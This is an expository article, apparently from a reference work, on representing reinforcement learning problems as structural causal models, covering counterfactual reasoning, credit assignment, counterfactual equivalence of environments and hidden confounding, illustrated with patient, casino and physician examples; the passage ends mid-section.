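# Causal graphical models of reinforcement learning and the decomposition of reward

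## Decision processes, causal models and three kinds of causal question

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the numerical rewards its actions bring. The standard mathematical description gives the probability of each next situation and each reward after each action. A causal graphical model describes the same problem in more detail. It has a variable for every situation, action and reward, and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In its fullest form, it also has a function that computes each variable from its causes and random noise.

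These functions let us ask about a single episode as well as about averages. We can ask whether the reward would have come anyway if the agent had acted differently, how much of it was luck, and how much a later action or another agent contributed. Decomposing reward means dividing it among these sources. The subject draws on both reinforcement learning and causal inference (the study of how to infer cause and effect from data). Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) write in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields developed with almost no contact.

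### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning problems are usually formalized as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. At each time step $t$, the agent sees the environment's state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. An MDP consists of the possible states and actions, together with the probabilities of each starting state, next state and reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds because one can always enlarge the state to include the whole past, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*.

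A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode is a trajectory, $\tau$, and its probability is a product:

$$p(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;p(r_t\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The agent controls only the $\pi$ factors. A new policy changes those and leaves every other factor unchanged, which is a claim about cause and effect.

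The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, $G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return.

Often the agent cannot see the state. A robot in a maze, for example, may see a door that looks just like doors elsewhere in the maze. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models such cases by adding a probability for each observation given the hidden state. The agent must choose its actions based on its history of observations, actions and rewards.

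The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

In a small example, an agent either treats a sick patient ($a=1$) or does not ($a=0$). The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Patients recover with probability 0.8 if treated and 0.5 if not. There is one state and one step, so the Q-values are 0.8 and 0.5. If the policy is to toss a fair coin, the value of the state is 0.65, and the advantages are 0.15 for treating and −0.15 for not treating.

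### The policy gradient and its baseline

Many algorithms improve a policy by adjusting its parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return. The formula for that direction is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G_0]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(G_t-b(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

After each episode, the update makes an action more likely if the return that followed it exceeded the baseline $b(s_t)$, and less likely if the return was lower. The baseline is usually $V^\pi(s_t)$. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that the formula counts only the return from step $t$ onwards, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

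The baseline does not change the expectation. For a fixed state, its contribution is $b(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)$, and since the probabilities always sum to 1, that gradient is zero. (The argument needs $b$ to be the same number whichever action the agent takes. A baseline that depends on something the action affects will in general bias the estimate.)

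The baseline does change the noise in the gradient estimate. The coin-tossing policy for the patient has a single parameter $\theta$, which sets the log-odds of treating, and the true gradient is 0.075. Without a baseline, one patient's contribution to the estimate is 0.5, −0.5 or 0, with a variance of about 0.157. A baseline of 0.65 leaves the mean at 0.075 and reduces the variance to about 0.051, roughly a third of its former value. The standard deviation across patients is still about three times the true gradient, and most of it comes from whether the patient happened to recover.

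### Structural causal models

The probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 describe what happens to patients on average, but not what about a given patient determines the outcome. A structural causal model (SCM) specifies this, which requires an assumption.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, define an SCM as a set of variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$, a set of independent noise variables $U_1,\dots,U_n$ with a probability distribution, and a function for each variable:

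$$X_i=f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i,U_i)$$

$\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of $X_i$. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect gives the causal graph, which has no cycles. All the randomness comes from the noise variables, and once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else. Murphy calls this way of representing chance standard practice in control theory as well as in the study of causality. Some definitions, including that of Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, also let two variables share a noise term, to allow for hidden common causes.

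For the patient, let $U$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $g(a)$ be the recovery probability, so that $g(1)=0.8$ and $g(0)=0.5$. The model is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } U\le g(a)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and a separate coin toss determines $a$. Oberst and Sontag give this form of noise model for a binary outcome. It reproduces both recovery rates exactly, since a uniform number falls below 0.8 eighty per cent of the time. One can think of $U$ as how hard the patient is to save. It stands for everything about this patient and this illness that the choice of treatment cannot alter.

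### Seeing, doing and imagining

*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note, sorts the questions an SCM supports into three kinds by the activity behind them: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns what one fact tells us about another, such as whether a symptom points to a disease. Doing concerns what will happen if we act, such as whether taking an aspirin will relieve a headache. Imagining concerns something that has already happened, such as whether the aspirin was the reason a headache went away.

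Seeing is ordinary conditional probability, $P(r=1\mid a=1)$, the recovery rate among patients who got the treatment. Doing is written $P(r=1\mid do(a=1))$, where "do" marks an intervention. An intervention replaces the function that normally sets $a$ with a new one, here the constant 1, and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. The new function can also be a policy, so switching from one policy to another is also an intervention.

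Outcome rates found by seeing (observing past choices) can differ greatly from those found by doing (imposing a choice). Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1, in which the noise variable is the patient's age, scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. Patients recover on treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if it is below a lower cut-off, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because everybody who gets it is too old, while 37.5 per cent of those on treatment 1 do. Yet giving treatment 0 to all patients would cure 40 per cent of them, while giving treatment 1 to all would cure only 30 per cent, so choosing the treatment with the higher recorded recovery rate would mean choosing the worse one.

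In the running example, a coin flip decides who gets treated, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average. Observing that someone was treated and intervening to treat them therefore give the same value, 0.8.

### What would have happened to this patient

Courts have to deal with questions such as whether treatment would have saved an untreated patient who failed to recover. As Oberst and Sontag note, a patient who sues for malpractice has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury.

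The patient's failure to recover is evidence about $U$. An answer of 0.8, the rate at which treatment works, would ignore this evidence. In *Structural counterfactuals*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) gives a three-step procedure for using it.

1. Infer the noise (Pearl's term is abduction). Without treatment the patient recovers when $U\le 0.5$. This one did not, so $U$ lies above 0.5. Nothing else is known about it, so it is now uniform between 0.5 and 1.
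2. Change the action. Replace the coin toss with $a=1$. The rest of the model, including the updated noise, stays put.
3. Recompute the outcome (prediction). Under treatment the patient recovers when $U\le 0.8$. Of the interval from 0.5 to 1, which has length 0.5, the part up to 0.8 has length 0.3.

The answer is therefore

$$P(r_{a=1}=1\mid a=0,\,r=0)=\frac{0.8-0.5}{1-0.5}=\frac{0.3}{0.5}=0.6$$

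where $r_{a=1}$ denotes the reward that the same noise would have brought under treatment.

In a hypothetical line of 100 patients ordered by their value of $U$, the first 50 recover with or without treatment, the next 30 recover only if treated, and the last 20 do not recover either way. A patient chosen at random from the whole line has an 80 in 100 chance of recovering under treatment. But the patient in question cannot be one of the first 50, because they all recover untreated. Of the remaining 50, 30 would recover if treated.

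The 0.6 depends on the line-up, which is an assumption, and other noise models with the same two recovery rates give other answers. A bigger randomised trial would not show which model is right, because it would only measure the 0.8 and 0.5 more precisely. As Pearl observes, one cannot test the same patient both with and without treatment. Counterfactual claims of this sort therefore need an assumption about the noise that claims about average effects do not.

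### Why a Q-value does not answer the question

The Q-value of treating is 0.8, and this remains correct for the patient who failed to recover, because a Q-value is an expectation given the state and the action, taken over all the noise that might still occur. It does not depend on the outcome of the episode. Mesnard and colleagues distinguish Q-values, which concern what would happen if the agent took an action, from counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if it had.

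The Q-value is nevertheless an average of counterfactual answers that differ from one episode to the next. Half of the untreated patients recover, and in this model all of them would also have recovered under treatment. The other half would have had a 0.6 chance of recovering under treatment. The average is $0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.6=0.8$, which equals the Q-value. The difference between the Q-value and the counterfactual answers disappears only when no relevant noise is left. If the state already included $U$, the outcome of each action would be certain in advance, so observing what happened would add no information.

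Calling the Q-value interventional also assumes that the agent learns from its own actions, chosen by its own policy, which in effect makes them experiments. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that learns from someone else's records may instead pick up spurious correlations, as the clinic example shows. A table of transition probabilities looks the same in either case, so Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee say that the standard definition of an MDP covers only one layer of the hierarchy, either seeing or doing, whereas an SCM of the same environment covers all three.

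### The credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning has had its own retrospective question since 1961, when Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem. A chess program receives its result, a win or a loss, at the end of the game. But Minsky wrote that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", and the result does not show which of them deserve the credit. He considered dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions would get a millionth, but thought this would work only in special cases where the decisions are nearly independent.

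Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, find that researchers agree on an informal notion of credit but define it mathematically in different ways. They use a simple case to show that an action can have a high value without deserving credit. Suppose the agent's first move alone decides whether the episode ends with a reward of 1 or 0. After a good first move, every later action has a Q-value of 1 (ignoring discounting), although none of them affects the outcome. The advantage is a better measure of credit here because it is zero for all the later actions, and many algorithms use it this way. But it is also an average, so the advantage of leaving the patient untreated is −0.15 whether or not that patient went on to recover.

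## Writing a decision process as a structural causal model

The patient example needed only one function, with one cut-off per treatment, because it had a single decision and two outcomes. A full MDP needs a function for every factor in the trajectory probability: the starting state, each transition, each reward and each action. *WOULDA, COULDA, SHOULDA* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) proves that suitable functions always exist, and the proof shows how to build them.

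### From transition probabilities to functions

Suppose a patient is in a stable condition today and will be healthy, stable or critical tomorrow, with these probabilities:

| | Healthy | Stable | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Not treated | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Keep the outcomes in this order and add up the probabilities from the left. The running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1 with treatment, and 0.3, 0.7 and 1 without. Then draw a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and take the first outcome whose running total reaches $U$. In symbols, if $F_{s,a}(k)$ is the running total up to the $k$-th outcome,

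$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,U)=F^{-1}_{s_t,a_t}(U)=\min\{k: F_{s_t,a_t}(k)\ge U\}$$

This is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function. A treated patient stays stable when $U$ falls between 0.6 and 0.9, an interval of length 0.3, which matches the table. The other entries match in the same way.

Because the same $U$ serves both rows, the function also settles which outcomes go together:

| $U$ | Share of patients | If treated | If not treated |
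|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 30% | healthy | healthy |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 30% | healthy | stable |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10% | stable | stable |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 20% | stable | critical |
| 0.9 to 1 | 10% | critical | critical |

Like the line-up of 100 patients, these pairs come from the choice of $f$ and not from the probabilities.

The recipe also works for continuous states, where the running total becomes a curve. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013; first presented in 2000) gives the example of a normally distributed next state and notes that most simulation programs already contain such a function. A program that draws random numbers and then computes the next state becomes $f$ once the random numbers are an explicit input.

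For an MDP with finitely many states and actions, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) uses a more general representation of the noise, in which each value of $U$ is a table that lists the next state for every combination of state and action. With three states and two actions, each table has six entries, so there are $3^6=729$ possible tables. Assigning a probability to each table fully specifies the transition model.

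### Rewards, actions and arrows

Rewards can be written the same way. A normally distributed reward with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is $m+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(U)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Many papers leave this noise out. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, for instance, make the reward a fixed function of state and action, so all the environment's randomness is in the starting state and the transitions.

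The policy may have randomness of its own. If it treats a patient in state $s$ with probability $\pi(1\mid s)$, the function is "treat if $U^a\le\pi(1\mid s)$". Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, give this noise its own variable, independent of the noise in the transitions. A deterministic policy simply ignores it. The whole MDP is then

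$$\begin{aligned}
s_0&=f_0(U_0)\\
a_t&=f_\pi(s_t,U^a_t)\\
s_{t+1}&=f_s(s_t,a_t,U^s_t)\\
r_t&=f_r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},U^r_t)
\end{aligned}$$

In the causal graph, each variable has an arrow from every argument of its function. An arrow runs from $s_t$ to $a_t$ because the policy takes the state as input. The transition function gives arrows from $s_t$ and $a_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and the reward function gives arrows from $s_t$, $a_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ to $r_t$. Each noise variable has a single arrow, to the variable whose function uses it. These arrows repeat at every step, and the graph has no cycles because no arrow points back in time.

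An arrow only allows for an influence, which may be zero. As Bareinboim and colleagues explain, the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. No arrow runs from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_{t+1}$, which is the Markov property. No arrow runs from $r_t$ to anything later, so a reward cannot affect what follows. If the reward is money that the agent can spend, the state has to include the agent's funds. Noise variables have no incoming arrows.

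The recipe does not determine the direction of the arrows, so the modeller has to put causes before effects. In a decision process, the order of events in time usually shows which is which. If the recipe instead generated tomorrow's state first and then today's action from it, the resulting model would still match every recorded frequency, but changing today's action in that model would not change tomorrow's state.

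### Hidden states and policies with memory

Buesing and colleagues set out their model for POMDPs, where the agent cannot see the state. The transition function stays as it was. A new function, $o_t=f_o(s_t,U^o_t)$, produces the observation, which in their notation includes the reward. The policy now takes as its input the history $h_t$, made up of all observations so far and all earlier actions:

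$$a_t=f_\pi(h_t,U^a_t)$$

In the graph, the path $s_t \to o_t \to h_t \to a_t$ replaces the direct arrow from $s_t$ to $a_t$, so the hidden state can affect the agent's choice only through what the agent has observed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the same three mechanisms for transitions, observations and actions, each with separate noise.

The noise can be spread unevenly across these mechanisms. Buesing and colleagues test their method on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10-by-10 grid. Every move has a fixed result, so the transitions need no noise. The randomness comes from the generated starting level, the agent's own choices, and a filter that blanks out each tile with 90% probability, showing it as empty. Working out what another sequence of moves would have achieved in a past game therefore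 requires inferring the starting level.

Hidden states make the noise harder to infer. In a fully observed MDP, each recorded transition gives information only about its own noise variable. In a POMDP, a surprising observation might be due to the filter, the last transition or the starting state, and evidence for one explanation makes the others less likely. The noise variables are independent before the episode, but as Buesing and colleagues note, conditioning on what happened makes them dependent.

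What counts as noise also depends on who is modelling. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a patient's DNA is noise for a physician who has no access to it and an ordinary variable for a physician who does.

### A new policy as an intervention

In this model, switching from a policy $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is an intervention that replaces $f_\pi$ with $f_{\pi'}$ at every step. The intervention does not change the noise distribution, because no arrow leads into a noise variable. One can therefore reuse the actual noise values from one policy under another, which transition probabilities alone do not allow.

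When they replace a policy, Buesing and colleagues keep its noise $U^a_t$ and change only the function, whereas Bareinboim and colleagues formally replace both, giving the new policy a fresh, independent noise term. The new policy's trajectories have the same distribution either way, but the answers about a single episode can differ. Suppose $U^a$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the old policy treats a patient when $U^a\le 0.5$ and the new one when $U^a\le 0.6$. The new policy would certainly treat anyone the old policy treated if the noise is kept, but would do so with probability only 0.6 if the noise is redrawn.

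The trajectory is a deterministic function of the policy and all the noise values, $\tau=\tau(\pi,u)$. In a two-day example, suppose a patient starts out stable and the noise values for the two transitions are 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose also that the running totals for a critical patient are 0.2, 0.7 and 1 with treatment, and 0, 0.2 and 1 without.

| Policy | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat | stable | stable | healthy |
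| Never treat | stable | critical | critical |
| Treat only when critical | stable | critical | stable |

Given the same random draws, the three policies end in three different places. The expected return of a policy is the average return of $\tau(\pi,u)$ over all the values $u$ might take.

Ng and Jordan turned this into a method for finding good policies. Their algorithm draws a set of noise sequences, which they call scenarios, once. It then runs every candidate policy on the same scenarios and averages the returns. This makes the estimated value a deterministic function of the policy, which standard optimisation methods can maximise.

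Reusing the noise can also reduce the variance of comparisons. In the one-step example, with recovery rates of 0.8 and 0.5 and a single cut-off model for both, the difference between the treated and untreated outcomes has a variance of 0.21 if both use the same $U$, and 0.41 if each has its own draw. The size of this reduction depends on the function, and Ng and Jordan accordingly warn that the choice of function can affect how well their algorithm performs.

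### Moving all the chance to the start

If the noise does not depend on what the agent does, it can be drawn before the episode begins. Ng and Jordan attach an infinite list of random numbers to the state. Taking action $a$ in state $(s,p_1,p_2,\dots)$ leads with certainty to $(f(s,a,p_1),p_2,p_3,\dots)$, so each step uses up one number. The agent observes only what it would in the original process, and never sees the list. The result is a POMDP with deterministic transitions, and its only randomness is in the starting state. Ng and Jordan call it "equivalent" to the original because every policy has the same expected return in both.

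*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) defines an equivalence between environments that requires more than equal returns. The paper treats reward as part of the observation and compares environments that have the same actions and observations. Two such environments are equivalent for $m$ turns if, for any policy and any history so far, every continuation up to turn $m$ has the same probability in both. A single agent then cannot tell which of the two it is in.

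Counterfactual equivalence is stricter, and the idea behind it is that several agents share one environment. If two of them are in the same state on the same turn and take the same action, they move to the same next state. To make this precise, Armstrong introduces the "environment policy", written $\omega$ here. It is a list that settles every chance event in advance: the starting state, the next state for each state, action and turn, and the observation for each state and turn. Environments $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ are counterfactually equivalent for $m$ turns if, for all policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and all histories $h_1,\dots,h_n$ of at most $m$ turns,

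$$\sum_{\omega}\mu(\omega)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mu(h_i\mid\omega,\pi_i)=\sum_{\omega^*}\mu^*(\omega^*)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mu^*(h_i\mid\omega^*,\pi_i)$$

Each side is the probability that $n$ agents, following these policies in one shared environment, see these histories. Setting $n = 1$ gives ordinary equivalence.

Armstrong's example has two actions, each with two equally likely outcomes. This is like an agent choosing one of two doors, each of which hides a prize with probability 1/2. In the first environment, a separate coin toss decides each door. In the second, one toss decides both, so both doors hide a prize or neither does. An agent that opens one door finds a prize half the time in either environment, so the two are equivalent. But if two agents share the environment, the probability that one finds a prize on the left while the other finds nothing on the right is 1/4 with separate tosses and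 zero with a single toss. The environments are therefore not counterfactually equivalent. An agent that found a prize on the left would have found one on the right with probability 1/2 in the first environment and with certainty in the second.

Armstrong's main theorem is that for any POMDP and any finite number of turns, there is a counterfactually equivalent POMDP in which transitions and observations are deterministic and all the uncertainty is in the starting state. The proof constructs this POMDP, each of whose states consists of an old state, an environment policy and a turn counter. The environment policy is drawn at the start with the appropriate probability, and each transition then looks up the next state in that policy and advances the counter. For the two doors with separate tosses, this general construction needs 488,281,250 states. A version made by hand needs eight: four hidden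 starting states, one for each arrangement of prizes, and four outcomes. The general construction also grows with the number of turns, and is infinite if the turns are unlimited.

In a deterministic version of an environment, each starting state defines a rule that assigns a history to every deterministic policy. Armstrong shows that if two deterministic versions of the same environment are counterfactually equivalent, the starting states that share a given rule have the same total probability in both. An agent that already knows how a deterministic environment works can learn only about the starting state, which it cannot change.

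The theorem preserves the pairing of outcomes but does not establish which pairing is right. By definition, Armstrong's environment policies draw the result of each state and action separately. For the stable patient above, the pair "healthy if treated, critical if not" therefore has probability $0.6\times0.3=0.18$. The function built from a single $U$ gives it probability zero. Both models fit the same MDP, but they are not counterfactually equivalent. Separate draws are a natural convention for doors with separate coins, but they seem less natural for a patient whose strength would help with or without treatment.

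### What the translation adds and what it assumes

Tsirtsis and colleagues note that a plain MDP helps predict future states and design policies, but does not help answer counterfactual questions about a single episode. Suppose the stable patient went untreated and became critical. In the single-$U$ model, $U$ must have been above 0.7. With treatment, this patient would have stayed stable if $U$ was at most 0.9, which has probability $0.2/0.3=2/3$, and would otherwise still have become critical. The patient could not have reached full health, although the MDP gives treated patients a 0.6 chance of it. Lally and colleagues repeat this calculation for every step of an observed episode. The result is a new MDP whose transition probabilities vary from step to step. It can be used to compute the combined consequences of changing several actions.

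Bareinboim and colleagues observe that standard reinforcement learning models leave the action open, to be set by whatever policy one wants to study. An SCM includes the function by which somebody chose the actions in the data, so it can represent a physician who acted on information that the learning agent lacks.

Writing a decision process as an SCM requires assumptions, the most important of which is that the noise variables are independent of one another. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, a 2025 paper on counterfactual reasoning, calls an SCM "Markovian" if this holds and each variable has at most one noise term. Independence over time means that a patient who did unexpectedly well on Monday has no better prospects on Tuesday than anyone else in the same state. If a strong constitution helps on both days, it belongs in the state, and if nobody can measure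 it, the MDP becomes a POMDP.

The policy's noise is independent of the environment's noise by design when the agent makes its random choices with its own random number generator. In other people's records, the two may be dependent. A good fit to the records does not show that they are independent, because the recipe can reproduce any recorded distribution with independent noise. For the clinic that gave treatment 0 to its oldest patients, the recipe would produce a model that matches the records perfectly but wrongly predicts that treatment 0 cures nobody.

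One must also assume that the other mechanisms stay the same when the policy changes, which would fail if patients behaved differently on learning how the clinic chooses treatments. Using the model on a real episode also requires inferring the noise well, which Buesing and colleagues regard as probably their most restrictive requirement. In their experiments, they trained the model that infers the starting level on examples that included the true hidden state. They warn that poor inference may lead one to blame the agent's actions for a bad outcome that the environment caused, and so to overestimate the alternatives.

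## Hidden common causes of action and reward

Records of other people's decisions often violate the assumption of independent noise, because the person deciding may have known or felt something unrecorded that also affected the outcome.

### Confounding

In the simplest case, the graph has an arrow from an action $a$ to a reward $r$, and a hidden variable $u$ has arrows to both. This is confounding, and $u$ is a confounder. Action and reward can now go together in the logs for two reasons: the action affects the reward, and $u$ affects both. An intervention on the action removes the arrow from $u$ to $a$, so only the first reason remains. In symbols,

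$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid a]=\sum_u P(u\mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid a,u]\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}[r\mid do(a)]=\sum_u P(u)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid a,u]$$

The two averages differ only in their weights. The first weights each value of $u$ by how common it is among cases where somebody chose $a$, and the second by how common it is overall. In the clinic that gave treatment 0 to its oldest patients, $u$ was age. If the clinic had recorded age and given both treatments at every age, we could have computed the second average from its records.

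*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives an example from hockey. A player close to the goal shoots only if healthy, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2. A coach whose records leave out the players' health sees that half of all close shots score. But if the coach orders every player close to the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots will score, because half of the players will be injured.

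More records of the same kind would not help the coach. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any decision process in which hidden variables may confound the actions, there is another with the same logged rewards and transitions but different effects of actions. In one of their examples, a shop manager regularly decides whether to restock, and the records show a reward one time in ten, whatever the stock level or the decision. The logged rewards would be the same if restocking made no difference to the reward or if the opposite of each decision would have brought a reward nine times in ten.

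### The casino

In the casino example, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, even the people making the choices are unaware of the confounders. Slot machines stand in pairs, one blinking and one silent. A gambler arrives at one of them and either stays or switches to the other. Sober gamblers prefer the silent machine and drunk ones the blinking machine, though they do not realise it. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and, independently, half arrive at a blinking machine. The casino has studied these habits, and its machines use cameras to adjust the chance of winning:

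| Gambler | Machine at arrival | Natural choice | Chance of winning if staying | Chance of winning if switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | silent | stay | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | blinking | switch | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | silent | switch | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | blinking | stay | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the logged play, both choices have a win rate of 0.15. Gamblers who choose to stay are equally often sober at a silent machine, where they win at a rate of 0.10, or drunk at a blinking one, where they win at a rate of 0.20, so their average is $(0.10+0.20)/2 = 0.15$. The calculation is the same for those who choose to switch.

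State inspectors must check that the machines pay out at least 30 per cent of the time, so they flip a coin to decide who stays and who switches. Staying then wins at a rate of $(0.10+0.50+0.40+0.20)/4=0.30$, and so does switching. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win half as often as the law requires. Neither the logs nor the experiment gives a reason to prefer one choice to the other.

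A gambler can still do much better by always doing the opposite of what they were about to do. This wins with probability 0.50 when the gambler is sober and 0.40 when drunk, or 0.45 on average. The inspectors' coin makes half of the gamblers follow their inclination and half go against it, so the inspectors' figure of 0.30 is the average of 0.15 for following it and 0.45 for going against it.

With only two actions, one can calculate the missing figure from the logs and the experiment as $(0.30-0.5\times0.15)/0.5=0.45$. With three or more, the experimental average for an action mixes the results for several intentions, and separating them generally requires an experiment that also records what each person intended.

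### Acting on an intention

The intention is informative because the hidden variables helped to produce it. A gambler who is about to stay must be in the first or last row of the table, and in both rows switching is better. The gambler can use this without knowing how drink or lights affect the outcome. Someone who knew the whole table and could see which row applied would also win 0.45 on average, so in this casino the intention provides all the useful information. In general, it provides only part of the information that knowing $u$ would.

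Bareinboim and colleagues define a counterfactual policy as one that takes the agent's intended action, written $i$ here, as an input. It gives the probability $\pi(a\mid i)$ of actually taking action $a$. The best such policy chooses

$$a^*(i)=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[r_a\mid i]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[r_a\mid i]$ is the average reward that $a$ would bring in the cases where the agent intends $i$. For $a=i$ this is the logged average. For any other action it is a counterfactual, since the agent left alone would have done something else.

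This counterfactual is unusual because an experiment can measure it. The experimenter interrupts the agent just before it acts, records its intention, and picks the action at random. If the agent changes its mind while deliberating, only its final intention counts. This method cannot show whether the untreated patient who failed to recover would have recovered with treatment, because that question arises only once the outcome is known.

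A counterfactual policy can ignore the intention, so the best one always does at least as well as the best ordinary policy. Without confounding, the two do equally well. In the casino, a standard learning algorithm that picks the machine itself averages 0.15 fewer wins per game than the best counterfactual policy, however long it runs. If the algorithm instead keeps separate estimates for each intention, its total shortfall after $T$ games grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so the shortfall per game shrinks towards zero. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the algorithm in the 2015 paper had less to learn by trial because it took the payouts for following an intention from the logs and tried only the other choices.

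*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that in medicine it is often impossible or unethical to overrule a patient's or doctor's decision, so the necessary data may not exist. This seems a serious limit on the method, because someone has to go against intentions many times to learn whether doing so increases the reward, and that is harmless at a slot machine but not necessarily in medicine. The paper suggests using records of whether patients complied with their assigned treatment, which also give a partial view of the hidden differences between patients.

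### Decision processes with hidden confounders

Zhang and Bareinboim (2016), in *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the idea to many steps. At each step a new, independent hidden variable $u_t$ can affect the action, the reward and the next state:

$$i_t=f_b(s_t,u_t),\qquad r_t=f_r(s_t,a_t,u_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=f_s(s_t,a_t,u_t)$$

Here $f_b$ is the behaviour policy, which produces the intention $i_t$. In the logs $a_t=i_t$, while a counterfactual policy sets $a_t=\pi(s_t,i_t)$. Because $u_t$ is drawn anew at each step, the Markov property holds both in the logs and under intervention, but the transition probabilities and rewards differ. In a POMDP the hidden state can persist, so the agent needs to remember its history.

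The Q-function now has three arguments, the state, the intended action and the action taken:

$$Q^\pi(s,i,a)=\mathbb{E}[r_a\mid s,i]+\gamma\sum_{s',i'}P(s'_a,i'_a\mid s,i)\;Q^\pi\big(s',i',\pi(s',i')\big)$$

The first term is the immediate reward of $a$ for an agent in state $s$ that intends $i$. The sum runs over the next state and the next intention, weighted by the probabilities they would have if the agent took $a$ now. Replacing the last factor with $\max_{a'}Q(s',i',a')$ gives the equation for the best policy. The intention enters in the same way as the state, so a standard algorithm can treat the pair $(s,i)$ as an enlarged state.

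For the shop, Bareinboim and colleagues set $\gamma=0.9$. Reversing the manager's decision earns an average reward of 0.9 per step, so the best policy has a Q-value of $0.9+0.9\times 9=9$. The best policy that depends only on the stock level earns 0.82 per step, a return of 8.2, and leaving the manager's decision unchanged earns 0.1 per step, a return of 1. An algorithm that ignores the manager can therefore earn most of the available reward here, but it can never earn the remaining 0.08 per step.

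Zhang and Bareinboim simulate a physician who decides at each of a patient's regular visits whether to give a drug. The state is the patient's corticosteroid level, low or high. The patient's mood and wealth, which the hospital does not record, affect both the physician's decision and how well the drug works. For patients with a low level, their table implies a 0.25 chance of a good health score when the physician chooses as usual, 0.55 when the choice is random, and 0.85 when the physician does the opposite of what they intend. Over 250 episodes, a standard algorithm collected a total reward of 13,278. Adding the physician's intention to the state raised the total to 20,335, and also starting from the logged data raised it to 20,574.

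The physician's intention can be just as useful when it is good. In another simulation, the physician's choices were the best available. The standard algorithms did no better than random guessing because they discarded those choices, while algorithms that took the intention into account did better.

Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that system designers face a trade-off between autonomy and performance. A system that replaces the human entirely loses nothing if there is no confounding, but otherwise it may perform worse than one that first asks what the human would do. They also give a planning algorithm for systems that can ask only a limited number of times.

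### Learning from one's own actions

Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent that learns online, by acting and observing the results, does not face confounding.

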